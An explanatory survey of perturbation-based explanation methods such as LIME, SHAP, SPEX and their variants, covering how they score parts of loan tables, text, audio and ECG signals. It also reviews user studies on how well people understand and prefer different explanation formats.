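# Perturbation-based explanations for text, audio and time series: choosing parts that people can understand

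## How perturbation-based explanations work and why their parts must be readable

A perturbation-based explanation scores parts of an input by how much they affect one prediction by a machine-learning model. To compute the scores, an analyst changes or removes parts of the input, runs the model again and records how the output changes. The analyst doesn't have to look inside the model, so the same procedure works for a neural network, a decision forest or a system whose owner keeps its workings secret. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published methods that work by removal. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are among the most widely used.

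Both are easiest to follow with tabular data. Suppose a bank's model uses two columns from a loan application, income and existing debt, and gives one applicant a 20% chance of approval. (The numbers are invented, and real models use many more columns.) LIME might return a ranked list of debt (−0.25) and income (−0.20). These numbers are attribution scores, and the minus signs mean that this applicant's debt and income both lowered the model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with a similar medical list, in which sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with what doctors know about flu, and a loan officer can compare the loan list with what loan officers know about debt.

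The comparison only works if the reader knows what the parts are. A column called "debt" is already a clear part, but someone has to decide how to divide a sentence, a song or a heartbeat trace, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do it.

### How LIME gets its scores

LIME starts from a choice of units, the parts of the input that it keeps or removes as a whole. In this example, the units are the two columns, income and debt. A list of ones and zeros records which units a copy of the input keeps, so (1, 1) is the original application and (1, 0) keeps the income and removes the debt. The bank's model does not accept blanks, so LIME replaces a removed figure with a filler, which here is the average over all customers. The interpretable representation consists of the list of ones and zeros and the rule for turning it back into an input the model accepts.

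Next come the copies. LIME picks at random how many units to keep, then which ones, and repeats this a few thousand times. It rebuilds each copy as a full input, queries the model, and gives the copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. With only two columns there are just four possible copies:

| Copy (income, debt) | What goes into the model | Model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
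| (1, 1) | both figures as filed | 0.20 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | own income, average debt | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | average income, own debt | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | both average | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Finally LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple linear formula that predicts the third column from the first. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

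Here *f* is the bank's model, *g* is a surrogate from the class *G* of simple models, *z′* is a list of ones and zeros, *z* is the input rebuilt from it, and the weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ for some distance *D* and width σ. The term Ω penalises complexity. In practice it caps the number of units that can have a score. LIME selects that many units with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits them by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

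On the four loan copies, the fit gives the values listed above, a constant of 0.667 and scores of −0.20 for income and −0.25 for debt. They add up to 0.217 for the original application, slightly above the model's actual output of 0.20. Income alone lowers the output by 0.10 and debt alone by 0.15, but together they lower it by 0.40, and a linear formula cannot represent the extra drop. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it.

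### How SHAP gets its scores

SHAP divides the same drop by a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which splits a joint payoff among players. Units take the place of players:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all units, *S* is any subset without unit *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the units in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the units in *S* come before *i*. The loan example has two possible orders. Adding income first changes the output from 0.60 to 0.50, and adding it after debt changes the output from 0.45 to 0.20, so the average change is −0.175. The same calculation for debt gives −0.225. The two scores add up to −0.40, which is the difference between the model's output for the average customer and its output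 for this applicant.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the model's output. A unit that is absent from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before, whichever other units are present, its score must not fall. LIME's weights, which its designers chose by judgement, break the first property in the loan example.

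Computing the formula directly is expensive, since *M* units have 2<sup>*M*</sup> subsets and twenty units already have over a million. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, gets Shapley values from a LIME-style regression with a different weight:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where |*z′*| is the number of units kept. With ten units, a copy that keeps one or nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014. LIME's weight falls steadily as more goes missing, whereas this one climbs again when almost everything is gone. For the full input and the empty one the formula divides by zero. The infinite weight then acts as a hard constraint: the surrogate has to match the model exactly at both ends, which removes the gap between 0.217 and 0.20. In practice KernelSHAP samples the subsets when there are too many to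 run.

LIME and SHAP agree here that debt matters most, but they can disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Four choices the formulas leave open

Neither formula mentions loans, words or sounds, so before anyone can run them, someone has to choose the unit, the filler, the way of computing scores, and the display that a user sees. The methods differ mostly in these choices, which the literature has treated unevenly. Covert and colleagues describe every removal method by how it removes features, which model output it analyses and how it summarises each feature's influence. By mixing the options, they built more than 60 new methods. But their scheme takes the features as given and ends at the scores,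 so it doesn't cover the choice of unit or display. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) does make the interpretable representation a separate module, optional for tables and compulsory for images and text. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a LIME variant for mixed inputs that requires a separate way of cutting and a separate filler for each kind of input.

Covering part of an image removes more or less information depending on the filler. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, give the example of a photograph that an image model labels "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. They cut it into 11 segments and covered all but one. The probability was still 78% when they painted each covered segment in its own average colour, as LIME usually does, but it was 56% with a random colour for each segment and 15% with black. Average colour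 mostly blurs the picture. In their tests on several sets of ImageNet photographs, it removed less information than any other colouring, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller.

Sarpong and Commey identify a problem with a well-known demonstration in the LIME paper, in which a model seemed to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. A patch of snow filled with its average colour is off-white and still resembles snow. The model may well have relied on snow, but this filler was a poor way to find out. They conclude more broadly that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and that authors should report them along with the scores.

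### When nobody can read the list

A wrong filler distorts the scores, but even with accurate scores, the wrong choice of unit can make the list useless. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) describes a decision tree that sorts audio clips into two classes. A decision tree is transparent because anyone can follow its branches from question to answer. On one path in this tree, a clip belongs to class A if its zeroth MFCC is below X and its third is below Y.

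MFCCs (Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) are numbers that summarise a sound's spectrum, the spread of its energy over low and high frequencies. Software cuts the sound into windows of 10 to 100 milliseconds, smooths the logarithm of each window's spectrum on a scale modelled on how people hear pitch, and compresses the result with a cosine transform. In Mishra and colleagues' rough interpretation, the zeroth coefficient follows energy, low coefficients follow broad shapes such as the resonances of a voice, and high ones follow fine detail such as pitch. It is unclear what a listener would hear when the zeroth and third coefficients are both low. The reason for the threshold X is also unclear, and it might reflect a fact about music or an accident of the training set. A real system in the same paper uses 120 summary values of this sort. A LIME list reading "MFCC 3: −0.25" would have the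 same form as the loan list, but a musician would learn nothing from it.

Going back to the raw sound does not help much. A waveform is a sound, or any other signal, written as a sequence of values over time. One second of audio in that system has 22,050 values, so an explanation would list 22,050 scores, each for an instant far too short to hear. Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued that nobody can understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight. Replacing a single value also usually leaves the output almost unchanged, so the scores would be tiny.

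Text models have the same problem as models that use MFCCs. They usually turn each word into an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and a reader can't look up what any one number means. Signals can be shown in a more readable form as a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and shade showing energy. But a spectrogram still contains thousands of points, which need to be grouped before people can make sense of them. Mishra and colleagues group them in their method, SoundLIME.

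### Interpretable representations, and why tables are the hard case

LIME lets the explanation use different parts from the model. The model can compute with embeddings while LIME switches whole words on and off. Sokol and Flach argue that the choice of parts determines which question an explanation answers, as well as how readable it is. Scores for single words show what would happen if a word were missing, but they don't measure the effect of word order. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No selection of image segments can explain that label, because the tint is in all of them.

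Sokol and Flach rate text most favourably in their comparison with images and tables. Spaces divide text into units that people recognise, and a text classifier accepts a shorter sentence, so words can actually be removed. They note that this second advantage comes more from the classifiers than from the representation, and they did not measure how different ways of splitting a text affect the scores. Image segments need a filler, which causes the problems already described. Tables, they say, need "by far the most complicated" representation, and an earlier version of the work, *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020), describes the problems as "particularly prominent for tabular data".

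The loan table's columns are readable, but their values are hard to represent as ones and zeros, because a debt of 12,000 can't be present or absent the way a word can. LIME usually sorts each numerical column into bins, often quartiles. A one then means "in the same bin as this applicant" and a zero means "in any other bin". When the applicant's debt falls in a middle bin, the zeros combine people with almost no debt and people with heavy debt. If the model approves the first group and refuses the second, their outputs average out, and debt may get a score near zero although the model depends on it heavily.

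Converting the list back into an input also causes problems. A zero does not specify which debt to use, so LIME draws one at random, and Sokol and colleagues trace part of the method's known instability from run to run to this draw. Sokol and Flach also derived the exact coefficients for a plain linear surrogate. They depend on how many sampled points fall in the bins that line up with the applicant's, so a person who controls the sample can change the explanation without changing the model.

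They propose letting a decision tree choose the bins, splitting where the predictions change. In tests on four standard data sets, using true labels in place of a model's predictions, the tree reached about the same purity as quartile bins with a fraction of the distinct codes. For tables only, an analyst can instead skip the binary representation and fit the surrogate directly to the columns. KernelSHAP also avoids bins, by filling a missing column with values from other rows, but the filled-in row can pair a surgeon's income with a student's debt, a combination that may be absent from the model's training data.

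### What readers do with the list

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model relies on. A common test, which Qin and colleagues use, removes units in order of rank, starting with the highest, and tracks the model's output. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out posts, and LIME's list for one of them included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for calling a text atheist, but they probably describe the classifier correctly, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

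Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested it on tabular LIME and SHAP charts with 46 people who had a background in machine learning or data science. The model sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high price from five columns. The study renamed the columns F1 to F5 because people in a pilot had reasoned from the column names instead of the charts. Each participant saw charts from one method for three homes, then predicted the model's output for two new homes, both of which the model had misclassified. LIME users predicted the output correctly in 20 of 48 cases and SHAP users in 15 of 44. Random guessing among the three classes would have given about 16 and 15 correct predictions.

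After participants also saw explanations of misclassified homes and counterfactual cases, the counts rose to 31 and 23. Some of that gain may come from practice, as the test homes were the same as before. The study also had no group without explanations, so it did not measure how much the charts helped. Interviews revealed two problems, even though the participants were technically trained and the data had only five columns. SHAP's charts use a different scale for each case, and people took a long bar for a large influence when every influence in the chart was small. LIME's bins confused people when one home was low-price because F1 lay between 0.26 and 0.36 and another because F1 lay below 0.26.

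Many evaluations instead ask people the easier question of which explanation they prefer. Preference ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because they are not checked against the model, or simulatability, because people don't have to predict what the model will do. They are also an unreliable measure of plausibility, since a person can like a chart for being short or familiar and still find its reasons strange. People's sense of their own understanding is unreliable too. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of two early tasks had been harder. Fifteen named the first, and one of them explained that by the second it was clear how to use the charts, but none of the 15 had answered the second task's questions correctly.

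## A comparison across images, text, audio and heartbeats

One practical advantage of preference ratings is that an experimenter can ask the same question about any kind of input. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of explanations for photographs, tweets, spoken words and heartbeats, and asked which was better. They collected 4,970 valid answers from 455 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. For tweets, people liked LIME's marked words best. For the other three, they preferred explanation by example, which shows training examples that the model treats as similar to the input.

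### How the study worked

Jeyakumar and colleagues trained one neural network for each kind of input and ran a separate questionnaire about each. The heartbeats came from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity over time.

| Input | Data set | What the model decides | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Cifar-10 | which of 10 kinds of object a photograph shows | 15 |
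| Text | Sentiment140 | whether a tweet is positive or negative | 12 |
| Audio | Speech Commands | which of 10 keywords a one-second recording contains | 6 |
| ECG | MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | which of 5 classes a heartbeat belongs to | 12 |

Each question showed a random test input, the model's prediction for it and two randomly chosen explanations. Jeyakumar and colleagues excluded anyone who answered too fast to have read the questions. They also asked participants whether they agreed with each prediction, and excluded those who failed a fifth of these checks. Few lay people can read an ECG, so the ECG questionnaire showed the true label and participants only had to say whether the model's prediction was correct.

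Five of the six methods mark parts of the input: LIME, SHAP, Anchor, saliency maps and Grad-CAM++. Anchor searches for an if-then rule, a few units whose presence almost guarantees the same prediction. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ use the network's internals. A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. Grad-CAM++ colours the regions that contributed most through the network's last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the input for patterns).

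The sixth method is explanation by example. Jeyakumar and colleagues found no open implementation, so they wrote one, ExMatchina. It records the activations *A* of the last convolutional layer for the input *x* and for every example *t* in the training set *T*, and retrieves the example with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\text{example}(x)=\arg\max_{t\in T}\frac{\sum_i A_i(x)\,A_i(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i A_i(t)^2}}$$

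It also takes the next highest to show several examples. This format needs no units, filler or attribution scores. The user sees whole examples and has to work out what they have in common with the input.

Audio was the hardest to display. Jeyakumar and colleagues made a video for each explanation, with the recording as its soundtrack. The video showed the waveform with the important slices of time highlighted, and a vertical bar moved across it as the sound played so that people could match what they heard to what they saw. For ECGs, the researchers highlighted slices of the plotted signal.

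### What people chose

The table shows what share of its comparisons each method won. The 95% confidence intervals extend 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points either side of each share.

| Method | Images | Text | Audio | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | not tested | not tested |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | not tested | 46.1% | 40.4% |
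| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | not tested | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Explanation by example | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |

Each win for one method is a loss for another, so the percentages in every column average 50%, and one very popular method lowers the rest. SHAP's 32.8% for ECGs includes its comparisons with explanation by example, which beat its rivals about 85% of the time. If SHAP lost to it as often as the other highlighting methods did on average, SHAP won about 42% of its comparisons with those methods. The same estimate for audio is 38%. SHAP was still the least popular way of highlighting a signal, but the gap was smaller than it looks in the table. SHAP's 59.9% for text also can't be compared directly with its 34.7% for audio, because it had different competitors. The text study, for example, included Anchor, which lost three-quarters of its comparisons.

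### Why marked words did well and marked signals did badly

Jeyakumar and colleagues say LIME succeeded with text partly because text is already divided into words, whereas for images they first had to choose an algorithm to cut the picture into patches. They also credit LIME's display, which labels words with a sentiment and shows the model's probabilities. The display may matter a good deal, since SHAP also scored words and did less well.

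Explanation by example was weakest on text because the nearest tweets often seemed unrelated to the input. In the paper's example, the model classed the tweet "Cooking with my stepfather" as positive, and ExMatchina retrieved three training tweets, one each about jogging with a mother, shopping with a friend and a glee club party. All three are cheerful, but it is hard to tell from them what the model based its classification on. Anchor did no better, giving only the word "with" as its explanation. For audio and ECGs, however, the retrieved examples were often very similar to the input, even in their background noise and the position of the word or heartbeat in the recording.

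Highlights on signals often fell in places that looked wrong. In audio they sometimes marked silence or background noise, and in ECGs they sometimes marked flat stretches instead of the spikes. An explanation can lose votes this way even when it is faithful. Jeyakumar and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises aeroplanes by the sky around them. People who expect the aeroplane to be highlighted will vote against an explanation that highlights the sky.

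Lay people are especially poorly placed to judge explanations for ECGs, because a flat stretch can be the part that matters. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 13 gradient-based methods with the parts of a heartbeat that doctors should check under medical guidelines. For ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, this is the ST segment, a low stretch between two peaks. Someone who expected highlights on the spikes would mark down an explanation that correctly highlighted the ST segment.

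Many of the methods had the opposite fault and favoured the tall parts of the signal. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, placed 14.7% of its positive scores on the ST segment, while random scores placed 38.1% there. One version of another method placed 4.6% there and a modified version placed 63.8%, for the same model and recordings, so at least one of them must be wrong about the model. Gumpfer and colleagues checked the scores against guidelines but did not test faithfulness, so neither their results nor a vote among lay people can show which version is right.

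### What the study left out

The audio and ECG results provide little evidence about perturbation-based explanations, because none of the methods in those two questionnaires worked by removing units. Jeyakumar and colleagues left out LIME and Anchor because adapting them was "non-trivial" and a poor adaptation would have been unfair to the methods. For images, audio and ECGs, they used SHAP's GradientExplainer, which estimates Shapley values from the network's gradients and scores every point in time in a signal. No participant saw an explanation that divided a signal into meaningful segments and scored each one, although Mishra and colleagues had published such a method, SoundLIME, three years earlier.

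Work on images suggests that the choice of unit could have changed the votes. In a small study in *ShapBPT* (2026), people ranked four explanations of the same picture. Two used Shapley-type scores with the same computing budget, but one divided the picture into rectangular blocks and the other into regions that followed the picture's contents. The one with rectangular blocks had the worst average rank, 3.24, and the one whose regions followed the contents had the best, about 1.8. LIME and Grad-CAM came in between.

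*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) makes a similar change of unit. It extracts nested shapes from the image, labels each by size and geometry, and runs KernelSHAP on the shapes, so an explanation can be given in words, such as "large elongated structure", as well as a heatmap. Participants also preferred it to standard methods. Neither result necessarily holds for sound, but together they make it risky to judge Shapley values for audio by SHAP's 34.7%.

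The display of the explanations is another confounder. In the NeurIPS reviews of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), one reviewer asked whether SHAP would have done better at a higher resolution, or the heatmaps with fewer colours. Another doubted that methods designed for images make sense on a waveform, which most people can't read. If so, explanation by example may have done best partly because people didn't have to interpret coloured slices of a plot.

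### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

Two reviewers also objected to the study's question. One pointed out that the study never defined "better". The other wanted participants to guess from the explanation whether the model was right, with a control group that saw no explanation. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer still recommended acceptance because three of the four reviewers found the study interesting enough as a first step. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that their results show which methods appeal to non-experts, not that any method is inherently superior.

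People can prefer one kind of explanation but be helped more by another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, had people work with a simulated AI that judged whether a meal was above a given fat content. It explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People preferred the photographs when predicting the AI's answer, but preferred the ingredient list when judging the meal themselves with the AI's advice. In this second task, they still noticed the AI's mistakes more often with the photographs. Jeyakumar's participants only chose between explanations, so their votes don't show which format they would have preferred, or used well, in a real decision.

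There is further evidence from images that examples can help people. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people working with an AI classified ImageNet photographs more accurately when they saw the three nearest training images than when they saw heatmaps.

Examples that closely resemble the input are convincing, but they can also hide a model's errors. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people to judge a model's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. One group saw the nearest training examples from the predicted class, and the other saw examples chosen for being typical of that class, even if they looked less like the input. On a five-point scale of how correct the prediction was, people rated the model's mistakes at 2.83 with nearest examples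 and 2.49 with typical ones, while their ratings of correct predictions hardly differed. When a model misreads a digit, the nearest examples from the predicted class are likely to be unusual ones that resemble it, which makes the mistake look reasonable. The two groups rated the explanations about equally helpful, so a preference study would probably have missed the difference. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a related result from a stock-trading task, where people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when it gave examples than when it gave features or rules.

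Preference and performance sometimes agree. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants overall liked explanations in words best and also did better with them than with feature-importance maps. But individual preference did not reliably predict performance, as the people who preferred the maps did not do best with them.

Explanation by example also has a faithfulness problem. ExMatchina's examples come from the model's internal activations, but they don't show which part of the input produced the match. For the network that recognises aeroplanes by the sky, the nearest neighbours will be more aeroplanes in the sky, and the user will assume that the network is recognising the aeroplanes themselves. One reviewer raised this case and thought it gave examples an unfair advantage over heatmaps, which would show that the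 network relies on the sky.

Prototype networks avoid part of the problem by comparing the input with examples as part of making the prediction. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) builds such networks for ECGs and audio. Each prediction depends on how similar the input is to stored patterns, each of which corresponds to a real training example or a section of one. People judged the ECG examples more favourably than those from an earlier kind of prototype network, but this comparison did not include highlights. Examples also carry a privacy risk that highlights mostly avoid, because someone who asks for an explanation of one heartbeat sees other patients' heartbeats.

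Nobody appears to have repeated the four-way comparison since 2020 with better units or a test of understanding. The closest recent study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), covers text, tables and images but not signals. In it, 128 people saw seven explanations, with and without a description by a language model, and rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works". The descriptions raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5. Across both conditions, highlighted words in a short biography scored highest, at 4.26, compared with 3.63 for a heatmap on a circuit board and 3.32 for a SHAP chart that summarises a whole data set. This fits the idea that words are the easiest units to read, but the study had only one text example and one image example, each with its own model and task, and it measured only how well people thought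 they understood.

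## Text: scoring words, phrases and sentences

Highlighted words did well in both of those studies. But words change one another's meaning, so a score for each word can mislead a reader even when it is calculated correctly. Inputs have also grown, and a language model's prompt may now contain thousands of words, too many for anyone to read a score for each.

### How LIME and SHAP handle a text

LIME treats each distinct word in a text as one unit. If a review uses "good" ten times, LIME deletes all ten at once and gives "good" a single score. It makes 5,000 shortened copies of the text by default. Mardaoui and Garreau note in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) that a copy's weight depends only on the share of distinct words that are missing.

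SHAP's software instead scores the token at each position in the text separately. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. The software usually replaces a removed token with a mask token, a neutral placeholder, so the other words keep their places. If a review praises "good acting" but complains that the plot is "not good", SHAP can give the two uses of "good" opposite scores, whereas LIME has to give them the same score.

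Sokol and Flach mention other units, such as word stems or n-grams, which are short groups of words that preserve some of the word order. Whatever the unit, the usual display highlights the text itself, with green for words that raise the output, red for words that lower it, and stronger shades for larger scores. This lets the reader see each word in its sentence.

Mardaoui and Garreau also proved what LIME's scores settle at as the number of copies grows. When the copies have nearly equal weights, the score of word *j* in a text with *d* distinct words is, up to a constant factor and an error that shrinks as *d* grows,

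$$\beta_j\approx\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid w_j\in x\bigr]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid w_k\in x\bigr]$$

A word's score is the model's average output over copies that keep the word, minus the typical average over copies that keep some other word. For simple models, the results are sensible. If a model only checks whether one word is present, that word scores 1 and all others score 0. If a small decision tree looks for "food", or for "about" and "everything" together, those three words get high scores and the rest get almost nothing. For a linear model that uses TF-IDF values (which are high for words that are frequent in this text and rare in others), a word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value.

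The proof guarantees little in practice, because the number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of *d* and, at LIME's default width, includes a factor of *e*<sup>160</sup>. In experiments, however, 100 runs with the usual 5,000 copies came close to the predicted values. The choice of width, which controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as words are removed, is a bigger concern. In one review, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

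### What single-word scores hide

In the decision tree, "about" and "everything" have no effect without each other. LIME gives both a positive score, so a reader can't tell that they only work as a pair. Negation causes more trouble, because one word reverses the effect of another. Suppose a sentiment model, again with invented numbers, gives 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". "Not" lowers the output by 0.1 on its own and by 0.8 when "good" is there. "Good" raises it by 0.4 on its own and lowers it by 0.3 when "not" is there. A method with one score per word has to choose between these effects or average them:

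| How the score is computed | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Add the word to an empty text | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Shapley value, which counts both effects equally | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| LIME, with the weights from the loan example | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Remove the word from the full text (leave-one-out) | −0.80 | −0.30 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.40, the full change from 0.5 to 0.1. But "good" scores only +0.05, so a highlighter would leave it almost uncoloured and the model would seem to hardly use it, even though the word moves the output by at least 0.3 in either context. Both methods' scores for "good" are calculated correctly, but LIME's has the opposite sign because it gives more weight to copies close to the original.

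If the analyst treats the phrase as one unit, it gets −0.40, which anyone can understand. That score hides something else, namely that the model responds strongly to "good" and that "not" reverses the response. To show this takes three numbers: −0.10 for "not", +0.40 for "good" and an interaction score for the pair,

$$v(\text{not good})-v(\text{not})-v(\text{good})+v(\varnothing)=0.1-0.4-0.9+0.5=-0.7$$

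*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from film reviews: "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. Masking "never" turns the sentence into a complaint, so its positive score correctly reflects the effect of masking, but the score looks absurd to a reader who takes it as a rating of the word itself.

### Grouping words before scoring them

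One remedy is to score groups of words first and then divide each group's score among its members. The Owen value, a 1977 extension of the Shapley value, does this by restricting the orders in which units can be added. The three words in "not good, sadly" can be added in six orders. If "not" and "good" form a group, the Owen value leaves out the two orders in which "sadly" comes between them and averages each word's contribution over the other four. The scores for "not" and "good" then add up to the score the phrase would get as a single unit.

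Partition SHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, applies the same rule to a tree of groups that runs from the whole text down to single tokens. With a balanced tree, the number of model calls grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each added token. If the method stops before splitting a group, all tokens in that group get the same score. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, could not find a paper describing Partition SHAP and had to investigate how it handles models that return only text.

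Grouping helps only if the tree groups the right words and the user sees scores at the right level. If "not" and "good" are in different branches, no group will give a score for just that phrase. If they are in the same group, a user who looks only at single words will still see −0.45 and +0.05 for the two-word text.

HEDGE, a method from 2020, groups words according to the model's behaviour. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the two sides interact least, so a pair like "not good" tends to stay together until late in the process. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider this more practical for long texts than merging single words into larger groups. But HEDGE measures importance by how far the predicted class's score exceeds those of the other classes, so it works for classifiers and not for generated text.

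### Scoring combinations of words

Another remedy is to report the interactions themselves. The difficulty is their number, since a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues rely on the observation that only a few combinations usually matter. Their method, SPEX, writes the model's output as a sum with one term for each combination. For the two-word example the sum is

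$$v=0.475-0.225\,s_{\text{not}}+0.025\,s_{\text{good}}-0.175\,s_{\text{not}}\,s_{\text{good}}$$

where *s* is +1 if the text keeps the word and −1 if it doesn't. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. Four times the last coefficient is the interaction score of −0.7.

A 100-word text has 2<sup>100</sup> coefficients, nearly all close to zero. SPEX finds the large ones with a technique from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients add up in random groups, few of which contain more than one large coefficient. When a group contains just one, further masks flip its sign in a pattern that depends on which words it involves, and a decoder identifies the words from that pattern.

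Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words in the text are masked. On long inputs, SPEX scored up to about 20% better on this measure than methods that score units individually. For one question with 128 sentences of background, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

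They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP identified the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

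SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination has a large coefficient, smaller combinations of the same words usually do too. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, learn such patterns well. ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on masked texts and then calculates the coefficients from the trees. With the same number of calls, it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear surrogate. Long texts still need many calls. The largest setting in their tests comes to almost 37,000 for a 512-word review, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large model billed by the call.

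The latest version is ProxySHAP, by Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It calculates interaction scores from the trees much faster and can then estimate a correction for the trees' errors. On 54 data sets, including some with language models, its scores were closer to the reference values than those of ProxySPEX. The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 units. For larger inputs of *n* units, it needs far more than *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup> calls for combinations of up to *k* units. Three-way interactions among 100 words would take many more than 10,000 calls, so it is better to skip the correction for most long texts.

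Interactions are still hard to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to match the full faithfulness of their trees, and highlighting text can't show 200 overlapping combinations. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand is slow.

### The trouble with texts full of holes

Critics object that deleting or masking words produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. "Her acting fails to impress" is still a normal English sentence, but SPEX and ProxySPEX mask half the words on average. The model's output for what is left of a review may reflect how it handles nonsense more than how it used the missing words. A high faithfulness score does not answer this objection, because faithfulness is tested on the same kind of damaged text.

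Mask tokens help only partly. BERT and related models learn by predicting masked words, but usually with about 15% of the text hidden, and generative models such as Llama do not learn from mask tokens at all. Deleting words affects even models that ignore grammar. The factor of 1.36 in Mardaoui and Garreau's result arises because TF-IDF vectors are scaled to a fixed length, so deleting some words increases the values of the rest.

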